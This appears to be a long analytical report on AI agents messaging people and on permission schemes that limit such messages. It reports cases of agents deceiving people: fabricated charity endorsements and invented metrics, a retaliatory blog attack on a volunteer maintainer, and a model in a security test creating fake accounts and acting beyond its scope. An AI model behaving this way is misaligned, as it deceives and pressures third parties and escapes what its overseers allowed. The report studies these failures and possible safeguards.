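In most trials of AI-written messages, people are asked to do something for their own health or household. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, includes 16 studies of AI that talks with patients or adapts its support to them, on matters such as quitting smoking and managing long-term illness. Fifteen found effects in a positive direction. That is encouraging, but this count doesn't show how large the effects were, and the dispute over nudges showed that favourable published results can mislead even when there are many of them.

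In one of those studies, a trial by John Piette and colleagues, an AI system used patients' feedback on how they were doing to decide how much contact each one got in a therapy programme for pain. It did no worse than ordinary telephone therapy and took much less of the therapists' time. An office agent could also adjust its contact to how people are doing, but these patients had a reason to want more contact.

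To learn what the AI adds, researchers need to compare its messages with ordinary ones. In one earlier trial, a chatbot for parents tripled the share of teenagers who got or booked an HPV vaccination, but the comparison group received nothing, so an ordinary text message might have achieved some of that increase. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) is better designed for this comparison because it assigned 915 American adults to receive no message, expert-written material, one AI-written message tailored to them, or a conversation with a chatbot. However, it measured only whether they intended to get screened, and people often don't act on such intentions.

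*Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that mainly tested whether AI phone calls to heart patients were feasible after they left hospital. In *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities*, an AI agent called Ana phoned 1,878 patients who were due for cancer screening and offered to send them a test kit. The researchers analysed the results afterwards and hadn't assigned patients at random, so the study can't reliably show how many patients acted because of the call.

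*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) reports a trial that comes closer to an agent that adjusts its follow-ups. For five weeks, a language model used each person's profile and past responses to write and update messages to residents of a Beijing university. The researchers recorded how much electricity and hot water people used. The trial had 233 participants in total, far fewer than the trials that detected effects of two or three points from ordinary reminders.

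Letting a language model choose its own approach also makes the result harder to review. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of personalised health messages, notes that older systems pick a technique first and then fill in a fixed template. A language model can choose the technique and write the message at the same time, and nobody can fully trace why it chose that technique. Klenk's test depends on why a sender chose a message, so it is hard to apply to a language model that works this way.

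AI can also reduce the number of messages. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* reports a Dutch field experiment in which an algorithm made decisions about collection calls, using notes that human collectors had written. The algorithm achieved higher repayment with fewer calls than human officers did. An employer who wants approvals on time may gain more from an agent that can identify who should not get a reminder than from one that writes better reminders.

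### Why the results differ

The main experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison explains the whole pattern.

| Experiment | What it measured | Contact | Did people know it was an AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Gift from a £1 bonus | One chat | No | AI raised giving over three times as much as canvassers did |
| Velez and colleagues, open | Opinion | One chat | Yes | 21 points |
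| Velez and colleagues, covert | Opinion | Brief mentions over eight weeks | Yes, but not that it had a goal | About 1 point |
| Choi and colleagues | Debt repayment | Repeated calls | Yes, from its voice | 9 points below humans after 30 days |
| *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* | Debt repayment | Loan collection | No | Above humans if the emotion fitted |

People in Velez and colleagues' open conversations knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds, so this knowledge can't be enough to make an AI ineffective. An argument can be just as convincing when it comes from a machine. Knowing the sender is an AI probably matters more when people comply out of duty or embarrassment, as many late borrowers do. If so, recipients who know this would be fairly open to an AI's explanations but would tend to resist its pressure. The secret instructions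 also explain less than they seem to, because the covert chatbot had far fewer chances to argue and said less each time.

None of these experiments tested an agent that repeatedly messaged a colleague about the same task. Choi and colleagues describe a similar case, but only as a thought experiment: a department chair sends an AI to ask a professor to join a tedious committee. They suspect that the professor would be more likely to refuse, and to refuse the chair's later requests as well. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a topic for future research, and they warn that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts.

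An employer with a few hundred staff could run the missing trial by randomly varying whether reminders came from the agent or a person, and whether each colleague was limited to one reminder or five. To see whether approvers still read the figures, the employer could also plant errors in the budgets, much as Hsu and colleagues suggest for bank reviewers.

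## What deployed agents have done to the people they contact

Nobody has run that trial, but some people contacted by agents have published accounts of what happened. One group of agents sent charities false endorsements and then thanked famous programmers, who were annoyed to hear from them. Another publicly attacked a volunteer after he refused its code. Hardly any of these messages altered a record belonging to the person who complained. These accounts show that a message can do harm by itself, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens.

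### False endorsements sent to charities

The non-profit Sage runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a goal and have their own computers and email accounts. In autumn 2025 one goal was to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". An agent built an online tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and four Claude models began promoting it to charities. For another goal, they wrote to journalists about a puzzle game they had made.

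AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the four models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and that most contained errors or made-up information. The models had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

One charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives replied separately, and both turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Other agents exaggerated this claim as they repeated it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Claude Opus 4.1, which had at first understood Heifer's rejection correctly, later told charities that Heifer was deploying it globally.

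In these emails the agents used the same tactic as in the fourth budget message, telling the reader that somebody else had already agreed. Nobody had instructed them to. The organisers searched the agents' recorded reasoning and found no stated intention to lie. Opus 4.1's notes included both the rejection and the supposed endorsement, without reconciling them. When an agent made up usage figures for the game, it wrote only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance" in its reasoning. That looks like manipulation on Klenk's account, because the agent chose the figures for their effect and disregarded whether they gave the reader a real reason. A reviewer who searched the logs only for a plan to deceive would have missed this manipulation.

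Checking the first few messages might not have helped much either. Most of the agents kept their first five to ten emails about the game accurate, then began to invent things. GPT-5 included false endorsements even though it sent only seven emails, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. These samples are too small to rank the models.

The people who received the emails lost a little time and may have believed something false. Heifer arguably fared worse, because its staff wrote two refusals and the agents then used its name to recommend the product it had refused. Heifer didn't receive those later emails, so a scheme that counted only a message's effect on its reader would leave out the harm they did to Heifer.

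### Thank-you notes on Christmas Day

On December 25, 2025, the agents' goal was "Do random acts of kindness". *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what one of them did from the project's logs. Claude Opus 4.5 used public code records to find an email address for Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and sent him several paragraphs thanking him for his career. That morning it had already written to the creators of two other programming languages, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum.

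The email to Pike said it came from an AI and asked him for nothing. He responded publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Much of his anger was about the money and equipment that the AI industry consumes, which made it especially galling to be thanked by one of its products for "striving for simpler software."

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the AI Village, thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. He was probably right, but lost time is a poor measure of what upset Pike. The project's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, describes "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers" and complaints from two other programmers, van Rossum and Dan Abramov.

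The organisers responded by telling the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Binksmith said they probably should have done so when the agents began writing to charities. The organisers later replaced the ban with an approval system, which Binksmith describes in *How the AI Village works*. Before contacting a real person, an agent must submit the recipient's name and the message. The organisers approve the message only if it offers substantial value to the recipient, because they had found that agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Replies to people who wrote first don't need approval.

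Most published permission schemes don't use this test. They hold outgoing messages because the messages could leak information or are hard to take back. The test suits messages to strangers, who owe the sender nothing. It could block even the plain budget reminder if applied strictly in an office, since the head of finance gets most of the benefit.

The system also depends on the agents' cooperation. Willison at first thought the organisers should have disabled the email accounts instead of relying on instructions. He then realised that an agent with a computer and a browser could register for a free account elsewhere unless someone told it not to.

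Contact from the same agents has also been welcome. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes offering to help at an event that the AI Village agents were organising in June 2025. An agent replied within 15 minutes. Schiavo had contacted the agents first, knew they were AI and was curious to see what would happen.

### A public attack after a refusal

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that only human contributors were allowed to work on that issue. Willison (2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh.

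In the post, the agent complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The agent had also looked into his coding history and personal information. *When Bots Byte Back* reports that it accused him of discrimination and insecurity and guessed at his psychological motives.

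A person whose code had been refused could reasonably criticise the policy in public, and part of the post did that. The attack on Shambaugh's character is harder to defend. He had already answered, so he needed no reminder, and speculation about his insecurity gave him no new reason to accept the code. But the attack did make refusing riskier for him, and perhaps for any maintainer who read it. The third budget message exposes a delay to one manager, whereas anyone who searches for Shambaugh's name might find the post.

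jmason.ie (2026), a blog whose author initially found the episode funny, quotes Shambaugh on what might happen next. He expected that a person who came across the post would be confused but would probably ask him about it or look up what had happened. He was less confident about another AI agent.

The news site Ars Technica then published a report that attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he suspected that the reporters had used a chatbot that couldn't open his blog, and the site admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. MJ Rathbun didn't write them and could hardly have predicted them, but Shambaugh now had two misleading articles to answer because he had closed its request.

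The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a post preserved by Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh says the operator described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but didn't protect Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A company checking its own model for a pattern of hostile messages might have seen only part of the pattern. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

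We can't tell from an anonymous account how much of this the agent did on its own initiative. 404 Media warns that people exaggerate what agents do independently, and that much of the striking activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, came from humans pretending to be agents. The damage to Shambaugh is the same either way, but the remedy may differ, because asking the operator to approve each post wouldn't stop an operator who wanted the attack.

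### Invented supporters in a security test

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted and that the Institute has since worked to improve its security and monitoring. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve data from a simulated network, so its actions against real people were outside the test's intended scope.

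### Cold emails from agents

Other recent complaints are about sales pitches and requests for help. A software developer who writes as JayJay mentioned his product in a long discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. Two agents found the comment, read his company's website, located his email address and wrote to him on the same day. One offered research on his competitors, and the other criticised his prices and offered marketing help. JayJay notes in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* that both said they were AI. He proposes that an agent send one message and write again only if it gets an answer.

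In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, published two emails he had received. One sender described itself as a Claude agent with $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Its operator had given it three rules to limit deception, which covered borrowing the operator's identity, forging documents or evading identity checks, and claiming to be human. None of the rules limited how many strangers the agent could bother while trying to make the money.

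Schneier guessed that the models' training data had identified him as someone to contact about security problems. If so, other agents may choose him for the same reason. JayJay's rule would stop one agent from writing five times, but it wouldn't protect a person who gets one message from each of a thousand agents.

Some unsolicited messages are relevant to the recipient's work. The Tom's Guide article *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* summarises a *New York Times* report about Cameron Berg, who had published a paper on whether language models report having experiences. A couple of months later, an agent using the name Isabella Cognita emailed him. According to Tom's Guide, agents that contact such researchers offer to discuss their own consciousness and help with the research.

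In *AI promotion*, the writer Robin Sloan objects to promotional emails that AI writes in the sender's voice. Sloan accepts unsolicited email that is sincerely personal or openly impersonal, but considers these messages rude and dishonest because the software pretends to be a person who admires the recipient's work. They also make it harder for people with genuine messages to get a reader's attention. A record of how the recipient responded wouldn't show this harm to other senders.

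### Nuisance, deception and pressure

These cases involve different kinds of harm, and a rule against one kind would often permit another.

| Case | Was it misleading? | Did it make refusal costly? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails promoting the benefits tool | Yes | No |
| Thank-you note to Pike | No | No |
| Post about Shambaugh | Possibly, since the agent guessed at his motives | Yes |
| Fake accounts in the Institute's test | Yes | Yes, through apparent pressure from other people |
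| Offers to JayJay | No | No |

The note to Pike and the offers to JayJay were only nuisances. An agent could pass a strict test for manipulation and still keep sending messages like these.

The emails about the benefits tool were deceptive, but ignoring them had no apparent consequences. They came from an unknown sender with no authority over the charities. The same false claim puts more pressure on the budget colleague, who would look like the only person in the department holding things up.

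None of these agents was repeatedly reminding a colleague about an overdue task, but the lack of a published case doesn't show that office follow-ups are harmless. An employee tired of the finance department's agent is more likely to complain to a manager or say nothing than to blog about their employer.

### How often it happens

These complaints came from people who could get attention. Pike and Schneier are famous in their fields, and Shambaugh's story was unusual enough for newspapers and magazines to report. People who delete an agent's email or find it useful leave no public trace. The published complaints could therefore cover only a small share of the harm, or they could be very unrepresentative of a mostly harmless practice.

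To estimate how often harm occurs, researchers need to know how many messages agents sent and what happened to each one. The AI Village's 300 attempts are a starting point, but most of the emails went to addresses that didn't exist, and only Heifer answered. The Institute's test also provides a count. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. But the Institute had disabled the model's usual cyber safeguards, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* warns that the test can't show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

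Sage has released more than a year of its agents' transcripts to researchers, who could count the unsolicited messages and check how many contained false claims. But they couldn't tell what most recipients thought, because most didn't reply. An employer can find out more easily by comparing its agent's logs with an anonymous survey of the staff who got the messages.

### How products limit their own messages

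Some developers try to reduce unwanted messages by improving the agent's judgement. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for workplace chat, used to rely on a simple filter that looked at each new message separately to decide whether the agent should respond. Since August 2026, the agent has also considered the rest of the channel, its memory and its standing instructions. It can reply, start a longer piece of work in a thread, pass the message to work already under way, or say nothing.

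Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) says that "an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one." The company grades Claude Tag's choices on criteria such as whether a comment would be useful, how confident the agent is, and whether a person would be better placed to answer. Anthropic says the update made Claude Tag roughly 30% better at deciding when to respond unprompted, but doesn't say how much of the improvement came from fewer unwanted comments.

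If Claude Tag repeatedly concludes that it has nothing to add in a channel, it stops following that channel until somebody mentions it by name. This should prevent a good deal of idle commentary, but it is less suited to limiting follow-ups. Because the rule depends on the agent's own judgment of whether it is useful, an agent chasing a missing approval could keep posting until the approval arrives, even if people have been ignoring it.

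Any member of a channel can also turn off "Respond automatically", so that the agent posts there only when someone tags it. This gives recipients a control that most permission schemes reserve for users and administrators. Its main weakness is that one person's choice affects the whole channel, so a junior employee may be reluctant to use it. Turning the setting off also may not stop follow-ups that a colleague requests by tagging the agent.

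The AI Village agents estimated poorly what recipients would value, which is a reason not to rely entirely on an agent's judgement. The Institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. It found that the model often went ahead with an attack even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so an agent may still send a message that it can recognise as harmful.

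Software outside the model can enforce a limit whatever the model decides. *Agent email policies*, a guide from Nylas, which provides email accounts for agents, recommends rules that the platform applies before an email is sent. One of its examples is an agent that gets stuck on a conversation and keeps sending messages. Developers can add checks in their own code for things the platform can't detect.

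In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to write to people first. Meta said a chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages. If the user didn't answer the first follow-up, the chatbot would send no more. Meta described these limits while testing the feature, and they may not apply to Muse, its newer agent.

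Under both Meta's limit and JayJay's proposal, an agent stops when someone doesn't reply, which protects people who find it awkward to refuse. The budget agent would send only the first of its five messages. That would sometimes be too strict, because in the vaccination trials a second reminder appeared to prompt a few more people to act.

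## Ways to count influence on people when classifying an agent's actions

An employer who wants something less blunt than stopping at the first unanswered message has roughly five designs to choose from:

- conduct rules, which leave the classification alone and rely on the model's training;
- approval for every message, as if each one changed a record;
- influence grades, which rate each message by its likely effect on the person receiving it;
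- caps, which limit the number of messages about a request and stop at a refusal;
- recipient control, which lets people decide whether and how often an agent may write to them.

The table shows the results of applying a simple version of each method to the five budget messages, assuming that the colleague never replies and hasn't opted out, and that the cap allows two messages.

| Message | Conduct rules | Approval for all | Influence grades | Cap | Recipient control |
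|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain reminder | Goes out | Waits | Goes out | Goes out | Goes out |
| 2. Same reminder again | Goes out | Waits | Goes out | Goes out | Goes out |
| 3. Copied to the manager | Probably goes out | Waits | Waits | Stops | Goes out |
| 4. False claim that everyone else has approved | Breaks the rules | Waits | Waits | Stops | Goes out |
| 5. Late-night appeal to guilt | Probably breaks the rules | Waits | Waits | Stops | Goes out |

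### Relying on the model's conduct rules

AI companies publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave and train the models to match. If the training works, an employer can keep all email in one class and rely on the model to write acceptable messages. This approach takes none of the user's attention, and the training shapes each message as the model writes it.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the company had reorganised its description, the Model Spec, around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected and to social and professional norms. A model that followed both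 values wouldn't send the false fourth message, and it should hesitate over the fifth, which takes no account of the colleague's evening. Copying in the manager is harder to judge because norms differ between offices.

The recipient has no formal standing. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level, where users can't override it, to user level, where they can do so explicitly. An AI model consulted for the commentary thought the move made no practical difference. Still, it lets the head of finance, who gets the approval, override the rule, while the colleague bears the side effects.

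Users can't change some limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to not letting anyone use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz found these red lines unchanged in the new version. They seem intended for more serious matters than a late budget. The new version also prohibits the model from getting around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. An agent arguably breaks this rule if it isn't allowed to enter an approval and wears a colleague down until they enter one without reading what they are approving.

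Another instruction requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd to mention only side effects, since direct effects must be equally real. The omission matters for follow-ups because the approval they seek is a direct effect, and it may be what most needs checking.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals with manipulation more directly. Claude may influence people with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, something has probably gone wrong. This check is better at finding hidden influence than at finding pressure. An agent would be uncomfortable admitting that it wrote at midnight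 because the colleague would be too tired to argue, but it could openly admit to copying in the manager, since the colleague can see the manager's name on the email.

A conduct rule works only as well as the model has been trained to follow it. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic trains its models to be honest, yet four of them sent charities false endorsements in the AI Village experiment. An employer who relies on conduct rules alone may not find out about such a failure until somebody complains.

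### Requiring approval for every message

At the other extreme, an employer can hold every message until a person approves it, as some published schemes do for messages to outsiders. The head of finance would then see all five budget messages before the colleague did.

All speech influences people, so a rule that counted any influence as a change would also count the agent's summary of the budget and its answer to a question from the head of finance. A workable rule would be narrower, applying to messages that the recipient didn't ask for and that request a particular act from someone other than the user. It would cover all five budget messages but leave the agent free to answer questions.

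A more serious weakness is that the reviewer benefits from the message. The head of finance may notice that the fifth message is pushy and approve it anyway, because the deadline is tomorrow. An approval rule protects the colleague only as far as the head of finance cares about the colleague's interests.

### How carefully people review requests

Adding requests may also reduce the attention each one gets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. If the budget agent sent five messages to each of six colleagues in a week, a head of finance who rejected requests at the same 3% rate would reject about one of the 30.

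Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test their attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers caught it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

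Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers knew that they weren't working on their own projects. A manager can also judge an email to a colleague more easily than a line of code. Auto mode isn't a ready-made substitute for that manager, because Anthropic designed it to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a pushy note to someone in the same company may be none of these.

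In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. The tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions, and the agent added the other seven without being asked. One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including "send or publish".

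| | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests seen by each person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approved an unrequested call to the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% of those asked |
| Approved an unrequested public post about travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% of those asked |

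The people who saw the most requests stopped the most unrequested actions, so more prompts did not mean less scrutiny in a session this short. The decline in scrutiny Anthropic measured was greatest after dozens of requests. Universal approval may therefore suit an agent that sends a few messages a week, but probably not one that works for a whole department.

Setting rules in advance gave people less protection, mainly because the rules usually left the decision for later. Of the 35 people who set them, 31 chose "ask" for "send or publish". When the agent later asked this group about unrequested actions of any kind, the group approved two thirds of them. Yan can't say why this group approved more than the others. The experiment compared whole designs, and all the late recruits went into this group, although the result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, only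 the difference from the group that approved everything was statistically reliable.

People in every group approved the phone call more often than any other unrequested action. They may have thought it useful or seen no harm in taking up a stranger's time. Either way, a head of finance with the same attitude would probably approve a reminder to a colleague without much thought.

Yan suggests turning repeated approvals into narrower rules, such as allowing all messages to a recipient whom the user has approved several times. That makes sense for a spouse or a regular client. But several approved follow-ups to one person may mean that the agent is pestering them, and the rule would remove the review just when it became more useful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) also warn that repeated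 approval may reflect fatigue and that permission systems shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

Reviewing a plan may work better than reviewing each message. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of them probably just wanted the work done differently, but they were reading the plans. The budget agent could ask once for permission to remind each colleague on Monday and Wednesday, copy nobody in, and then stop. The head of finance would approve one plan instead of up to 30 messages and would see the whole series before it began.

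### Grading messages by their likely influence

A permission scheme can save the reviewer's attention by holding for review only the messages most likely to unduly influence someone. To do this, software has to rate each message on several attributes before sending it.

| Attribute | Where software could look | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Staff directory | A new employee or a stranger |
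| Power to refuse | Reporting lines and the list of recipients | The sender has authority over the recipient, or the message copies in someone who does |
| Earlier contacts | Sent messages and replies | Several unanswered messages, or a refusal |
| Framing | The text and the time of sending | Guilt, urgency, or claims about what others have done |
| Stakes | The record that the request concerns | A large budget |
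| Whether the resulting act can be undone | The rules of the budget system | Approval releases the money at once |

The final attribute would correct a weakness in schemes that call a recommendation fully reversible even if the act it leads to is not.

Existing proposals supply part of this design. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, a paper from a company that builds such controls, Wang (2026) proposes attaching a record to each action with ten facts about the boundary it crosses, including who owns the destination, whether the public can see it, whether the data is sensitive, how reversible the action is, and whether anyone can stop it before it runs. In tests on 96 recorded actions, removing these facts made the system worse at deciding which actions needed review. But none of the ten concerns the recipient's power to refuse, so a message to a senior director and one to an employee on probation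 could have identical records.

In Wang's approach, the system should miss as few serious cases as possible without using more time than the reviewers have. Influence grades fit that approach well because they let the system rank messages. If the head of finance has time to read three messages a day, the system should send the three that put the most pressure on someone.

Some of the grades would be unreliable. Yan also built a language-model classifier that labels tools from their names and descriptions, and ran it ten times on each of 20 tools. It gave the ten clear tools the same labels every time, but gave five of the ten difficult ones different action labels on different runs. Judging whether a sentence appeals to guilt is probably harder than judging whether a tool deletes files. Counting unanswered messages and checking whether a manager is copied in are much easier, so an employer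 could start with those.

A colleague who receives an agent's email might find the grades insulting, because treating their decision as something the agent brought about seems to deny that they are an adult who can decide for themselves. Part of the answer is that the grades restrict the agent and leave the colleague free to approve, refuse or ignore the request. The grades also depend on whether the colleague can refuse without being punished, which autonomy depends on.

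The objection is stronger when a high grade delays useful information. A warning that the finance system will freeze a department's spending on Friday could strongly influence the colleague because it is a very good reason to act. Holding it back would treat the colleague as someone to be shielded from facts. A well-designed grade would therefore give little weight to influence from true and relevant information. But software can judge that only by assessing the framing, which is among the hardest attributes to label.

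### An illustration with six colleagues and a million customers

One way to put a number on influence is to multiply three things:

expected influence = number of recipients × change in probability × stakes per act

The change in probability is how much more likely a person is to act because of the message. The illustration below uses 1.4 percentage points, the average from the government nudge-unit trials, for both colleagues and customers. The stakes are invented. Each colleague is responsible for a $200,000 budget, and each customer might make a $10 purchase.

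| | Six colleagues | A million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Expected extra acts | 0.084 | 14,000 |
| Stakes per act | $200,000 | $10 |
| Expected influence | $16,800 | $140,000 |

The message to customers has about eight times as much expected influence as the other message, even though no single purchase matters much. A scheme based only on the effect on each person would miss this. The result also depends heavily on the stakes. If each budget were worth about $1.7 million, the two messages would have equal expected influence.

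The weakest assumption is that both groups respond equally. A colleague who hears from the head of finance's agent may be much more responsive than a member of the public who gets a government letter, especially if the agent copies in a manager. If the third budget message raised one colleague's chance of approving by 30 percentage points, its expected influence would be 1 × 0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000, more than three times the figure for all six colleagues in the table.

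The formula also leaves out much of what made the five messages objectionable. A lie and an honest explanation get the same score if they work equally well, and a failed guilt trip gets zero. It leaves out the people who don't act, though they may have been annoyed or lost part of an evening. It doesn't record whether the extra acts are good or bad, or whether people would have done the same thing a week later anyway.

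A worse problem is that the formula can understate the risk of repeated messages. Suppose a first reminder raises the chance of approval by 2 percentage points and a fifth raises it by 0.2. The formula makes the fifth look ten times safer, even though it is more likely to be pressure. An employer who used this number to decide which messages to review would skip the later ones. The formula is more useful for deciding which campaigns deserve attention than for judging the next message to one person.

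Another difficulty is that nobody can observe what a person would have done without the message. A company with a million customers can estimate the average effect by withholding the message from a random 100,000 and comparing the two groups. An employer with six colleagues can't do this, because if it wrote to three and not the others, the smallest difference it could find would be 33 percentage points.

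That is a good reason to distrust any exact figure for influence, but actions can still be classified. Permission schemes hold deletions for review without knowing whether anyone would have needed the file. They can also hold a message because it is the fourth in a week or because it copies in a manager, both of which can be checked before the agent sends it.

### Caps that stop at a refusal

Caps on messages avoid most of these estimates because software only has to count the messages. An employer might allow two messages about each request, several days apart, since a second reminder seemed to help some people in the vaccination trials. The budget agent would then send its first two messages and tell the head of finance that the colleague hasn't answered. The head of finance could phone the colleague, who might explain what is wrong with the figures.

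The cap has to apply to all messages about the same request, in any thread or channel. A colleague who owes approvals to several departments could still get messages from several agents, so the employer would also need to track the total number each recipient gets.

The cap stops the lie in the budget example only because the lie came fourth. It would have allowed the same lie in the agent's first message. Corrections of earlier mistakes should be exempt from the cap.

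An agent that stops at a refusal also has to work out what the person has refused. Salerno and colleagues point out that users may reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. Similarly, a colleague who says "not before I've seen the figures" is refusing the request only until they see the figures. The cap should then block repeats of the request but let the agent send the figures.

An end date is another simple limit. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a classroom exercise in which students inspect add-ons for agents. One add-on keeps checking a student's to-do list after the work session ends, to bring up unfinished tasks later. Its code is harmless, but the agent's standing authority to keep running is a risk. Students can fix this by making the reminders opt-in and giving them an end date. The budget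 agent's permission to follow up with people could also expire on Friday, whether or not everyone had approved.

Once a cap is reached, the software could pass the next message to a reviewer instead of ending the exchange, and include the history that a single approval request usually leaves out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this kind of history helps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only the earlier steps show that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

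Eighty volunteers used four approval screens, with 20 assigned to each. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
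| Details, the user's original instruction, and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising that information around the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower than with the plain log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

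Hossain and colleagues studied forbidden uses of data and tools, and a reviewer might react differently to pressure on a colleague. But the history of a follow-up is easy to summarise. The screen for the fifth budget message could show that the colleague has had four messages this week, hasn't answered any of them, and has already seen one copied to their manager. Like the statements in the experiment, this gives the facts and leaves the judgement to the reviewer. The head of finance would also find it harder to say later that the message had looked like a routine reminder.

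### Letting recipients decide

All the designs so far leave the decision to the model, the user or the employer. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders who never dealt with it. For follow-ups, the obvious choice is the recipient.

Recipient control also best addresses the worry about autonomy. The colleague can say how much is too much, so software doesn't have to estimate it. One person might want a reminder every morning until the approval is done, while another might want one email and then a phone call from a human. An employer could collect these preferences once and apply them to every agent in the company.

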